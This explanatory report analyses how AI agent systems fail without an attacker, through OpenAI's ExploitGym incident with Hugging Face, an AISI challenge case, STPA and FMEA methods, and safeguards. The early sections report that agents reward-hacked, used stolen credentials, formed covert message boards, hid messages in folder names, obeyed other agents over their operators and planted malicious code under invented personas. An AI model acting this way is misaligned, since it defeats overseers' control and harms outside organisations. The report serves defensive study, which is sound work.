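OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Even if the agents discussed all 198, they discussed only about 213 tasks in total, so at most about 15, or 2%, of the 700 tasks that some model had solved came up.

A task that no model has solved may still be possible, but ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved with the flaw the agent is supposed to use, a larger share than no model has solved. OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, however the agent had obtained it, so OpenAI's models may have "solved" some of these tasks by cheating.

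The agents' persistence led to trouble when tasks were difficult. OpenAI had trained the internal research model to keep working for a long time, and its agents rarely gave up. The more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. This pattern is hard to separate from the effect of impossible tasks, because an agent can stop once it solves its task, but one with an impossible task keeps going until it gives up, cheats or runs out of budget.

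Training had also rewarded cheating. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings in unauthorised ways increasingly often as training went on. This is reward hacking, and it differs from goal drift because the model had learned the habit before it saw an ExploitGym task.

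The fourth cause was cooperation. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work and exchange messages through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to agents without the tool. In rare cases during training, an agent would leave a note somewhere, perhaps as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the training run OpenAI reviewed, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

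Agents in contact with one another also adopted each other's goals. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. It had no trust boundary separating other agents' requests from its operator's permission.

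OpenAI inferred these causes afterwards from records, and nobody has measured their separate effects, so they are only plausible contributors. A better test would be to rerun the evaluation in a secure copy of the environment and change one thing at a time, for example by removing the unsolved tasks or giving each agent its own package store.

On 13 May, an agent in training used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file, so individual agents were already prone to using other people's credentials before July. In July, one agent could find credentials, a second could use them and a third could build on the result, while hundreds more searched for the next step. Much of this failure looks like what Yang and colleagues call interaction-amplified, because it could begin with one agent but the group gave it far greater reach.

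### One event in two threat models

This was an internal failure for OpenAI. Its agents violated a protected property without any adversary involved: the isolation of test runs from one another and from outside systems. Hugging Face experienced it as an external attack in which someone used stolen credentials, ran code on its servers and took private data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was written before anyone had made the connection, so it describes an "attacker" using an autonomous agent system. The company reported the matter to law enforcement. It wondered whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or was running a freely available one, and did not suggest that the agents might be acting without a human attacker.

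That mistake did little to hinder the defence, because Hugging Face had to close the hole, replace the credentials and rebuild the affected machines whoever was responsible. Safety filters did slow it down, which is another example of a security control causing harm. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the company switched to an open model on its own computers.

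OpenAI's network controls were meant to address risks such as uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and poor visibility of what a model did online. None of the risks OpenAI names involves agents contacting one another. The incident contradicted several assumptions behind the test environment, and OpenAI could not have found the cause by looking for an intruder.

| Assumption | What happened |
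|---|---|
| Each run is independent of the others | Agents read notes from other runs, joined their projects and took over their work |
| A package store only stores packages | It also became a message board and a route to the internet |
| Agents without a collaboration tool will not collaborate | They built their own means of communication |
| Clearing the store ends the problem | Agents set up a new board within two days of its return |
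| An agent's influence ends with its run | On 19 July, agents running on a different model found and reused keys and code that earlier agents had left behind |
| The tasks have solutions | Agents with unsolved tasks dominated the board |

The message board returned after the rebuild. Staff had repaired the store as they would after an intrusion, by closing the hole and removing what the intruder had left. But the research model had been through training while the earlier board existed, and the rebuild did not remove the habits it had learned there.

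The same gap may help explain why, on 27 June, the responders let the test continue even though they knew agents were using the store to communicate. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit neatly into traditional categories of safety or security incident. After the incident, it began drawing up rules for when staff must escalate such cases, alongside tighter isolation and monitoring.

Even so, the threat-modelling lessons in OpenAI's report are mostly about attackers. OpenAI warns that criminals and other hostile groups will soon use teams of agents like these, and says defenders should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. This is sound advice for a company in Hugging Face's position. But a company that runs many agents also needs to ask what they might do together when nobody is attacking, which OpenAI covers separately, under alignment.

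### How unusual was it?

OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals. It also stresses that the test ran without the safeguards in its commercial products. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, models were up to 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and surrounding software of production ChatGPT. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

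These results are good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary customer's agent. They are less reassuring about testing, where developers deliberately remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. The number of agents also matters, even when the rate per agent is lower. A hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and one agent was enough to start the main board. Seven agents might never have formed a working group, but the experiment measured only how individual models behave, so it can't show whether they would have.

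The scale of the attack was more of an "outlier" than the coordination was. Agents built message boards during ordinary training tasks in May, were using one in June, and built another in July after staff wiped the old one. Broken tasks are also hard to avoid in large training runs, as OpenAI says, and the company deliberately made its models persistent because persistence is useful.

Critics have objected to the tone of OpenAI's account as well. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic and that its technical report contains almost none of the agents' reasoning. The second complaint is fair about the technical report, but the shorter post OpenAI published with it quotes the agents repeatedly. That post also calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra, one of the three investigators, uses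 the same phrase in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, and adds that the incident might be the last such warning.

A smaller case from the same month suggests that unplanned coordination is not limited to OpenAI's models or its package store. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

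One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. The coordination was tiny in scale, and most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, so the case is weak evidence of how often such coordination happens.

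The circumstances in AISI's case overlap with OpenAI's in some respects. The challenge was hard, and setup errors made some runs look impossible without going beyond the intended task, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The channel was different because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. They could leave messages for one another without breaking into anything, and separate package stores would not have kept the runs apart.

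## How can a threat model include failures that nobody causes on purpose?

Microsoft's format for describing a threat begins with a threat actor, but safety engineers have two established methods that don't need one. Engineers using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) go through a system part by part and work out how each part could fail. Those using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) start from the losses they want to prevent and look for decisions that could cause those losses.

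### Going through the parts

An engineer doing an FMEA lists the components of a system, the ways each one can fail, and what each failure does to the rest. The engineer then rates each failure by how severe it is, how often it occurs and how likely somebody is to detect it, and deals with the worst first. In the invoice system, one entry might be "the executor misreads an amount". The effect is an overpayment, and the rating depends on how well the verifier reads amounts.

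The method suits machines whose parts fail separately. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the method assumes parts behave the same alone as they do together and do not affect one another through feedback loops. The handbook describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them all, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as intended, so an engineer looking for faulty parts would have found none.

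Agents often break the assumptions behind failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). If three executors each stay within their daily limit but together overspend the company's budget, no executor has failed, so the overspending doesn't fit naturally into an FMEA. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against FMEA for this reason when they analysed an AI coding agent in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*.

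FMEA is more useful for sorting failures that have already appeared. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMEA's severity ratings for a group of agents that checks audit documents for unrecorded debts. Over 220 runs, fixed rules sent the monitors' 243 critical findings to people and the other 10,210, which were less serious, to automatic tracking. This makes the workload manageable, provided the severity ratings are right.

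### Starting from the losses

In the first of STPA's four steps, the analysts list the losses that the system's owners and users would find unacceptable, then the hazards that would lead to those losses in the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, so "two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance" becomes "aircraft keep the minimum distance". A protected property such as "no payment without a matching order" is a constraint of this kind.

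Next, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who directs whom. Each controller sends control actions to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the result. A controller can do harm while working correctly if its information is wrong. On the Mars Polar Lander, the landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them.

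The third step is to examine each control action for ways it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four, which the table illustrates with their example of an aircraft's automatic brake and with the invoice system.

| How the action is unsafe | Automatic brake | Payment by the executor |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No braking during landing | An approved supplier goes unpaid |
| Wrongly given | Braking during a normal take-off | The executor pays an invoice with no matching order |
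| Mistimed | Braking starts too late after touchdown | The executor pays before the verifier has approved |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed enough | A monthly payment continues after the contract has ended |

Each entry has to include the controller, the action, the type of error, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. The circumstances matter because every action on the list is sometimes correct. For example, the company wants the executor to make payments, but not when the order is missing.

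Analysts also have to assume that safeguards could fail, so they keep "the executor pays without an order" on the list even if the verifier should catch it. In the last step, they write scenarios that explain why each unsafe action could happen and why a correct action might not have its intended effect.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison made, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, while taking less time and money. This claim calls for some caution because Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, and the handbook refers readers to workshops at MIT, where she works, for details of the comparisons. Still, the ferry and Mars lander accidents are of a kind that a search for broken parts would miss.

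William Young and Leveson adapted STPA for security as STPA-Sec. The losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe actions stay the same, and analysts add deliberate acts to the possible causes only in the last step. For example, the executor might pay without an order because its instructions lost a condition, or because a fraudster hid a command in the invoice.

A threat model can include both attacks and accidents by giving them a shared entry for the unsafe action and separate entries for the causes. Identifying the unsafe action before its causes reverses the usual order of a security analysis, in which the team thinks about attackers early and may never get to accidents.

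### Recent uses on AI agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the steps of STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. There is no attacker, and the calendar and email tools both work properly.

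The researchers listed the people affected, what each of them values, and what they lose if the agent fails to respect it. The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting value prompt notice. The researchers therefore set two rules. An email must leave out anything private to anyone but its recipient, and the agent must notify every participant after each change. A program then searched every sequence of steps, up to a set length, in a formal model of the system. It found leaks when the rules were absent and none when software outside the agent enforced them. The guarantee applies only to the model so far, and it depends on somebody correctly labelling what is private.

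Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Their control structure has three controllers: the safety and security staff, a software engineer and the agent itself. One unsafe action is a shutdown command that comes after the agent has done harm. The staff are right to give the command, and it works, but it comes late because an approval procedure takes too long or the alert sits in a queue. The paper appeared in June 2026. The next month, OpenAI began stopping its tests eight days after its agents had first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

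The same researchers also used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to look for slow deterioration. Its users ask what happens when several ordinary activities all vary within their normal range at once. In one pattern, staff grant more exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken every check. A single STPA of the company's design could easily miss this, because the design stays the same.

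Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They also used a language model to suggest scenarios, which could have skewed the selection. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses this problem by applying STPA to a hazard-analysis tool that relies on a language model. The paper treats the model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers whose actions can be unsafe.

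### The invoice system without an attacker

Suppose the invoice company's managers instruct the orchestrator to pay approved suppliers by the due date, "only with a matching order". The orchestrator summarises the instructions for the other two agents, and the verifier now has to approve each payment before the bank sends the money. An STPA analysis of this system would examine four control actions: writing the summary, dividing the batch, paying and approving.

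During a long batch, the orchestrator's summary shrinks to "pay approved suppliers by the due date". A genuine supplier then sends a €4,000 invoice by mistake, for goods the company had asked about but never ordered. The executor pays it. The verifier checks the payment against the summary, finds an approved supplier and the right date, and approves it. The threat model entry might read as follows.

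- Loss: the company pays €4,000 for goods it did not order and may not get the money back.
- Unsafe action: the executor makes a payment when no order matches the invoice, and the verifier approves it.
- Cause: the orchestrator's summary leaves out the condition, and both of the other agents rely on that summary.
- Path: the managers' instruction goes to the orchestrator, the shortened version goes to the executor and verifier, and the payment goes to the bank.
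- Warning sign: the summary lacks a condition that the original instruction contains. A later sign is a growing number of approved payments with no order number.
- Response: the company holds the batch, restores the full instruction and rechecks every payment made since the last complete summary. The verifier then works from the original instruction and the order records.

The early warning sign is more valuable because it can appear before any money leaves. Checking for it also requires no judgement about whether an invoice looks suspicious, because a person or a simple program only has to compare two texts.

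Suppose the summary is complete, but the executor and verifier run on the same model. A Canadian supplier's invoice and the matching order both say "$12,500", meaning Canadian dollars, and both agents read it as US dollars. If a Canadian dollar is worth 70 US cents, the company pays US$12,500 for goods that cost US$8,750. The threat model entry for this failure is shorter.

- Loss: the company overpays by US$3,750.
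- Unsafe action: the executor pays too much, and the verifier approves it.
- Cause: both agents run on a model that assumes a plain dollar sign means US dollars.
- Path: each agent reads the documents separately, so no message carries the mistake from one to the other.
- Warning sign: the payment is in a different currency from the one in the supplier's contract.
- Response: the company recovers the money, checks past payments to foreign suppliers and has ordinary software take the currency from the contract.

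Restoring the missing instruction would fix the lost condition but not the wrong currency, because in that case the agents already had the right instruction. Both entries end with "the verifier approves a wrong payment", but they need different responses, and the team can see this only by writing down the cause and path of each.

Neither failure appears among the six threats in the attacker-first model. Both suppliers are genuine, nobody has altered a record, and every agent stays within its permissions. The security engineer drew no trust boundary between the orchestrator and the agents it directs. Restricting who may write to the memory would not have helped, because the orchestrator is supposed to write the summary.

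The attacker-first model still helps limit the damage. Under its rule that the executor may pay only approved accounts, the €4,000 at least goes to a real supplier, which might return it. The company could not learn from STPA alone how a fraudster hides a command in an invoice, so the team also needs people who know how attackers work.

### Estimating likelihood without a suspect

A security team can estimate how likely an attack is partly from who would gain by it, what skills they have and what it would cost them. None of this helps with a lost condition, which has no attacker. But a company can run its own agents thousands of times to estimate how often this happens. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published a toolkit in 2025 for analysing the risks of agents that one organisation controls. The table applies its five tools to the invoice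 system.

| Tool | What the company could learn | What it could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How a lost condition affects a whole batch over many runs | How often this happens with real invoices |
| Observational data | How often real summaries omit the condition | What would happen in situations that have not yet arisen |
| Baselines | Whether three agents make more wrong payments than one agent or a team of clerks | Whether either rate is acceptable |
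| Red teaming | Whether a serious failure is possible and what sets it off | How often it would happen in ordinary work |
| Capability benchmarks | How accurately a model reads invoices | How it behaves when it depends on other agents |

A simulation runs the real agents in an artificial environment. The company would connect its three agents to a pretend bank and run the same batch many times, since results vary from run to run. Reid and colleagues also recommend rewording the agents' instructions without changing their meaning. If the number of wrong payments then changes a lot, the original result is a poor guide to how the system will behave after the next small edit.

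Observational data includes logs, messages and the reasoning that agents write down. Logs can be too long for people to read, so companies often have a language model look for signs of trouble. They should check that model's judgements against people's before relying on them, and check again whenever the agents or the judging model change. They should also be cautious about an agent's stated reasons, which may not reflect how it arrived at an action.

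Red teaming usually means simulated attacks, but Reid and colleagues include tests with no attacker. Testers might give two agents contradictory goals, withhold a fact from one of them, interrupt a tool or replace an agent with a faulty one. They can find rare failures faster this way than by waiting for them in ordinary runs.

### Putting the fault in on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault and recording what follows. Netflix popularised a version of it with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down parts of a service to see whether the rest keeps working. *MA-Mesh* (2026) adapts the idea to groups of agents by stopping an agent mid-task, altering the text sent to its model, or corrupting messages between agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks each injected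 fault in the record of the run, so testers can follow its effects from one agent to the next.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the lost condition. The researchers ran groups of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair, and disturbed the messages between them. When a message with the evidence for a decision never arrived, the system always gave an immediate sign that something was wrong. When the message arrived with part of the evidence missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no such sign. In one run, a message lacked three required pieces of evidence, but the verifier accepted it because it otherwise looked normal.

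This suggests that a company can't rely on its agents to report an incomplete summary. However, the final answer in that run was correct and counted as a failure because the evidence for it was missing, so the 76.2% is not a rate of wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues removed evidence, whereas the orchestrator in the invoice example removes an instruction, and a verifier may miss one more easily than the other.

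The experiment also showed that the arrangement of the agents mattered more than the model. An arrangement in which the deciding agent received the evidence directly as well as through the verifier succeeded in 53.0% of disturbed runs, compared with just over 3% for two arrangements without the direct route. In a matched set of runs, switching to this arrangement turned 19.3–27.0% of failures into successes, while switching models did so for at most 4.5%. The direct route was left undisturbed, so the result shows the value of a second source only when the same fault doesn't affect both.

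Fault injection can mislead if the system already has other defects. When Boston and colleagues planted errors in their audit documents, the results looked the same as those from clean documents because a larger fault in how the system's parts fitted together had hidden the effect. A company that saw no difference might wrongly conclude that its agents could cope with the errors. It therefore needs to compare runs with and without injected faults, and to check that the runs without them work.

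The biggest limitation is that the tester decides how often the fault occurs. Copying the pattern of real incidents can make tests more realistic. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of faults for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, on incidents found in 1,774 software repositories. This shows which faults are relatively common, but a company still needs its own records to find out how often they affect its agents.

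### From test results to an estimate

The invoice company can combine these tools by breaking the failure into stages. Suppose its logs show that 2% of invoices reach the executor with a summary that lacks the condition, and that one invoice in 200 has no matching order. The company then injects the incomplete summary into 200 test runs, each with an unmatched invoice. The executor pays in 120 of them (60%), and the verifier approves 90 of those 120 payments (75%). The chance that any one invoice leads to a wrong payment is

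0.02 × 0.005 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.000045

At 50,000 invoices a year, that is about two wrong payments. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem, since a run of 1,000 typical invoices would have about a 96% chance of producing no wrong payments.

The calculation assumes that incomplete summaries and unmatched invoices occur independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of all invoices arrive in a rush at the end of the month. In the rush, 11% have an incomplete summary and 2% have no matching order. At other times, the figures are 1% and one in 300. The yearly averages are unchanged, but the expected number of wrong payments rises from about two to between five and six. The company should therefore measure each stage under the conditions that make failure most likely.

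Such calculations are harder when a system has several agents. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) offers a way to calculate the risk that remains along a single path to failure, but notes that its central theorem does not yet cover groups of agents, whose controls overlap. A company can still calculate the risk of one path at a time, as above, but it should not add up the results if one bad summary could cause several of the failures.

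Simulated conditions also differ from real ones. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. With a factor of five, two wrong payments a year would become ten. The data don't determine the factor, so someone has to choose it by judgement. Multiplying also fails when a simulation produces no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. In that case, the company should start from the highest failure rate that its tests could plausibly have missed.

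Testing in stages is a better protection against an unrealistic simulation. Reid and colleagues describe four stages: simplified simulations, tests in an isolated but realistic environment, a small pilot with extra supervision, and full use with monitoring. Each stage risks a little more, and its results can be compared with what the previous stage predicted. If the simulation predicted two wrong payments in 50,000 and a pilot of 1,000 invoices produces three, the company should find out why before it goes further.

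The stages have their own weaknesses. A pilot can look safer than normal use because people watch it more closely and correct problems that would otherwise grow. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. A test can therefore cause real losses, so it needs a threat model too.

Test results also go out of date. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with a memory changes from week to week even if nobody updates it. A company that tested its agents in January may be using noticeably different ones in June.

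### Does the list ever end?

Attackers want something, which narrows down what they might do. Accidents have no such limit, so a list of the possible causes of internal failures would never be finished. The orchestrator's summary could lose the condition because the batch was long, the wording was awkward, or a file failed to load, among many other reasons.

The number of unsafe actions is much smaller. With four control actions and four ways for each to be unsafe, the invoice company has sixteen questions to answer, fewer than the sixty that STRIDE produces for a diagram with ten elements. Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". Their claim covers the types but not the circumstances, since one type can produce several entries and an analyst may miss some, such as what happens when two currencies use the same symbol.

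The team also doesn't need to pursue every cause. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2023) recommends starting with a few broad scenarios, looking for a solution to each, and adding detail only where there isn't one. The scenario "The executor does not know that an order is required" covers every reason why the summary might be incomplete. If the payment software rejects any payment without a valid order number, the team can stop there. Otherwise, the team has to look more closely at how summaries lose conditions.

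Every entry leads back to a loss, so the team can rank entries by the size of the loss before estimating their likelihood. Like a list of attacks, this list has no natural end, and security teams have long handled attack lists by ranking the entries and stopping at some point.

### Behaviour nobody foresaw

Emergent behaviour is harder to include in a threat model. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines it as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of its separate parts. By that definition, studying each agent separately will not reveal it. *FLARE* (2026), which describes an automated method for testing groups of agents, adds that no existing work formally describes everything such a group might do, so a team has no complete set of behaviours to work through.

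A threat model can forbid a result without predicting the behaviour that leads to it. If the bank refuses to send more than €20,000 a day, the company stays within its budget even if the executors request more, whether by coincidence, by copying one another or in some way nobody has imagined. Richard and colleagues similarly argue that established testing methods never required engineers to list every behaviour in advance, only to limit what the system could do so that a sample of tests could represent the rest.

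Agents weaken those limits too, because they choose their own tools and sources of information. After reviewing 240 testing practices, Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. Narrower claims are possible if testing methods mature. For example, a company can test and enforce the claim that "no payment above €10,000 leaves without a person's approval", whereas "the agents will pay invoices safely" is too broad.

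Teams can also foresee the general form of some emergent behaviour. Using two imagined settings, an electricity grid and a welfare system, Darius and colleagues described patterns that could arise when agents interact, including herding among trading agents, silent collusion on prices, and communication that nobody had designed. They published the study in December 2025, five months before OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in a package store.

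Nobody could be expected to predict the package store's exact role from a study of electricity grids. But a team that had written down "test runs must not influence one another" could have asked what the runs shared, and the package store would have been one of the answers. STPA can reveal dangerous connections only between the parts that analysts include in their diagram, so the analysis would still have failed if the team had left the store out because it seemed to be just supporting infrastructure.

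Some uncertainty will remain after any analysis. Where evidence is lacking, Richard and colleagues propose giving test results an expiry date and making a specific person or body responsible for the remaining risk. The invoice company could repeat its tests every three months and after any change to a model or prompt, and name a manager to decide whether the agents may keep making payments in the meantime.

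## Which safeguards work when there is no attacker to keep out?

A spending limit caps an agent's payments whatever the reason for them, but a password can't stop a wrong payment by an agent that has permission to pay. A company worried about internal failures therefore needs to check which of its safeguards depend on spotting an intruder.

Yang and colleagues compare defences by asking which path to harm each one interrupts, what it can observe, what it can change and when, what it has to trust, and what remains repairable if it fails. They had attackers in mind, but the same questions apply when agents lose a condition or misread an amount. The table sorts common safeguards by what they do.

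| Purpose | Safeguard | Internal failure it addresses | Does classical security supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit damage | Least privilege, isolation, spending and rate limits | Any failure that ends in a costly action | Yes |
| Prevent | Structured handoffs and restated conditions | Lost conditions and misunderstandings | Partly: ordinary checks cover the format of data, but not whether an instruction is complete |
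| Prevent | Sanctioned channels, with other routes closed | Unplanned coordination | Partly, through network controls |
| Detect | Monitoring of each agent | Unusual actions by one agent | Yes |
| Detect | Monitoring of the whole group | Error cascades and harmful combinations of permitted actions | Partly, through shared logs |
| Detect | Checkers that run on different models | Correlated failure | Partly: separation of duties is similar, but assumes that people err independently |
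| Recover | Stopping agents and revoking access | Any failure still under way | Yes, but the order must also reach agents that other agents started |
| Recover | Undoing actions and repairing shared records | Errors that have already spread | Partly, through backups |

### Limiting the damage

Least privilege, isolation and spending limits are the parts of classical security that carry over best. Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires.

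The most the invoice company can lose depends on its spending limit and how quickly it notices a problem. If the executors can pay out €20,000 a day between them and somebody checks the accounts every five working days, wrong payments can cost at most €100,000. Checking daily would reduce this to €20,000 without blocking any genuine payments. Lowering the limit to €4,000 a day would reduce the maximum loss by the same amount, but would delay many genuine payments.

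Limits on permissions can fail when agents delegate. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an old problem in which a party that lacks permission asks one that has it to act on its behalf. Language models are especially prone to this because their training seldom teaches them to question the authority behind a request. Suppose the verifier can't make payments but notices an unpaid invoice and tells the executor to pay it. The executor may treat the message as an order from the company, which in effect gives the verifier the power to pay even though nobody has attacked the system.

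Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at each delegation and checking it again before every important action. A check at the start of a task is not enough, since a manager may withdraw a permission while the agents are working. They also recommend limiting how many agents can run at once and how often they can make requests. Such limits would have helped in Anthropic's experiment, where agents sent 2.4 million requests to a shared queue.

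None of these limits would stop a single wrong payment of €4,000, because any limit low enough to stop it would also block much of the company's ordinary business.

### Preventing the failure

The simplest prevention is to give agents less freedom. Reid and colleagues found that some organisations under strict regulation pass a task through a fixed series of stages, often with only one agent active at a time, and hand over the original request in full. This leaves little room for misunderstanding but makes the system less able to handle unusual cases.

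When agents do need to brief one another, a structured handoff can replace free text with a form. In an example invented by Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's assistant to book a trip to Sydney. The assistant sends the booking agent an accurate but incomplete summary. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. Empty form fields for departure airport and cabin class would prompt the booking agent to ask.

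A form for the invoice system could include a required field for the conditions on payment. This should help, since restoring a lost condition reduced forbidden actions to zero in the tests by Chen and by Sun and colleagues. But a form covers only the information its designer thought to include, and a completed field can still be wrong. For example, a format check would accept an amount of 125,000 even if the invoice listed a different amount.

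Xie and colleagues built claim-checking software that can catch wrong content. If a claim contradicts confirmed facts, the software returns it to the sender. If the software can neither confirm nor reject a claim, what happens next depends on the setting the operator has chosen. The fastest setting forwards the claim with a label, the middle one verifies it if it came from an influential agent, and the strictest always verifies it.

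The table compares these settings with three other defences. The figures are averages over three toolkits and three kinds of planted message.

| Defence | Results free of the error | Results free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable result | Time per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 seconds |
| Claim checks, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 seconds |
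| Claim checks, middle setting | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 seconds |
| Claim checks, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 seconds |
| A guard that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 seconds |
| A guard that controls which agent acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 seconds |

The two guards often stopped the error by stopping the work. A guard that rejects a whole message because of one false claim also withholds true claims that the next agent needs. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe the same kind of harm in their scenario of a filter that strips context from a database query. A team that measured only how many errors got through would have rated both guards highly.

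These results are weaker evidence about honest mistakes than about attacks, because the researchers planted every error and most of the benefit came from blocking messages with false claims to authority. A plainly stated error is closer to an honest mistake. In the toolkit LangGraph, plain errors reached no more than about 12% of final results without any defence, so there was little to prevent, and 4–8% with claim checks. The checks helped more in MetaGPT, where they reduced the share from up to 47% to 4% or less. They also depend on a trusted reference. The invoice company has its purchase orders, but agents writing a market forecast may have nothing comparable.

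Instructions and the software around a model can also prevent harm. OpenAI reports that attempts to compromise infrastructure can drop more than 100-fold when a model runs with a commercial product's system prompt and software instead of the plainer prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

This was a preliminary test by the developer, and "can drop" describes a possible result rather than a typical one. OpenAI's report also attributes the commercial setup to ChatGPT in one place and to its coding agent, Codex, in another. Because the prompt and the software changed together, the result does not show which one made the difference. Software outside the model can enforce a rule for as long as it runs, but an instruction in a prompt may lose its influence over a long task or be left out of a summary.

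Sanctioned channels address a different failure, in which agents coordinate without their operators' knowledge. Operators can provide a channel they can read, but they also have to close the other routes, which is hard. After OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July, agents wrote their messages in folder names instead of in files. Almost any shared service that accepts text could be used this way, so it is safer to give agents separate services than to search shared ones for messages.

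Some channels have to stay open. For these, Reid and colleagues suggest automatically rewording messages before delivery, which can block many hidden signals but not all. But at the invoice company, rewording could weaken the condition "only with a matching order".

### Detecting it

Watching each agent separately isn't enough. In the duplicate payment example, each agent's records look normal, and the fault shows only when somebody compares them. Yang and colleagues note that a monitor close to one agent may record its exchanges in detail, while a monitor of the whole group may have to rely on coarser records. A company therefore needs both. Reid and colleagues add a check of the final result against the user's original request, because the result can still be wrong when every agent has done its own part correctly.

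Shen and colleagues report that adding simple review steps did not close the ethics gap between their AI organisations and single agents. Coding agents in the study's software teams already needed a colleague's approval, but reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. A reviewer that sees only the same narrow task as the author is unlikely to notice a condition the task left out.

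Extra reviewers can also share the author's blind spot, and then they help little. Reid and colleagues recommend using different models and, when agents vote, hiding the other votes until each has answered. But different models often make the same mistakes, so giving a reviewer different information may help more. The invoice company could use an ordinary program that looks for two payments against one order, regardless of what the agents have written about them.

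A reviewer can also examine actions before they happen. OpenAI's auto-review feature uses a second model to check actions that need special permissions and either block them or ask the user. In preliminary tests on records from the Hugging Face incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

Catching most dangerous actions may not be enough if an agent can keep trying. Suppose a reviewer has a 95% chance of catching each dangerous action, independently of the others. If an agent makes 50 attempts, there is a 92% chance that at least one gets through. If the company stops the agent at the first alarm, that chance falls to 5%, because an agent whose first attempt is caught cannot make a second. The company's response to an alarm can therefore matter more than a small improvement in the reviewer.

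Xie and colleagues' software shows the same thing. When it could not block messages, it still used about 35,000 tokens per run but did hardly better than no defence.

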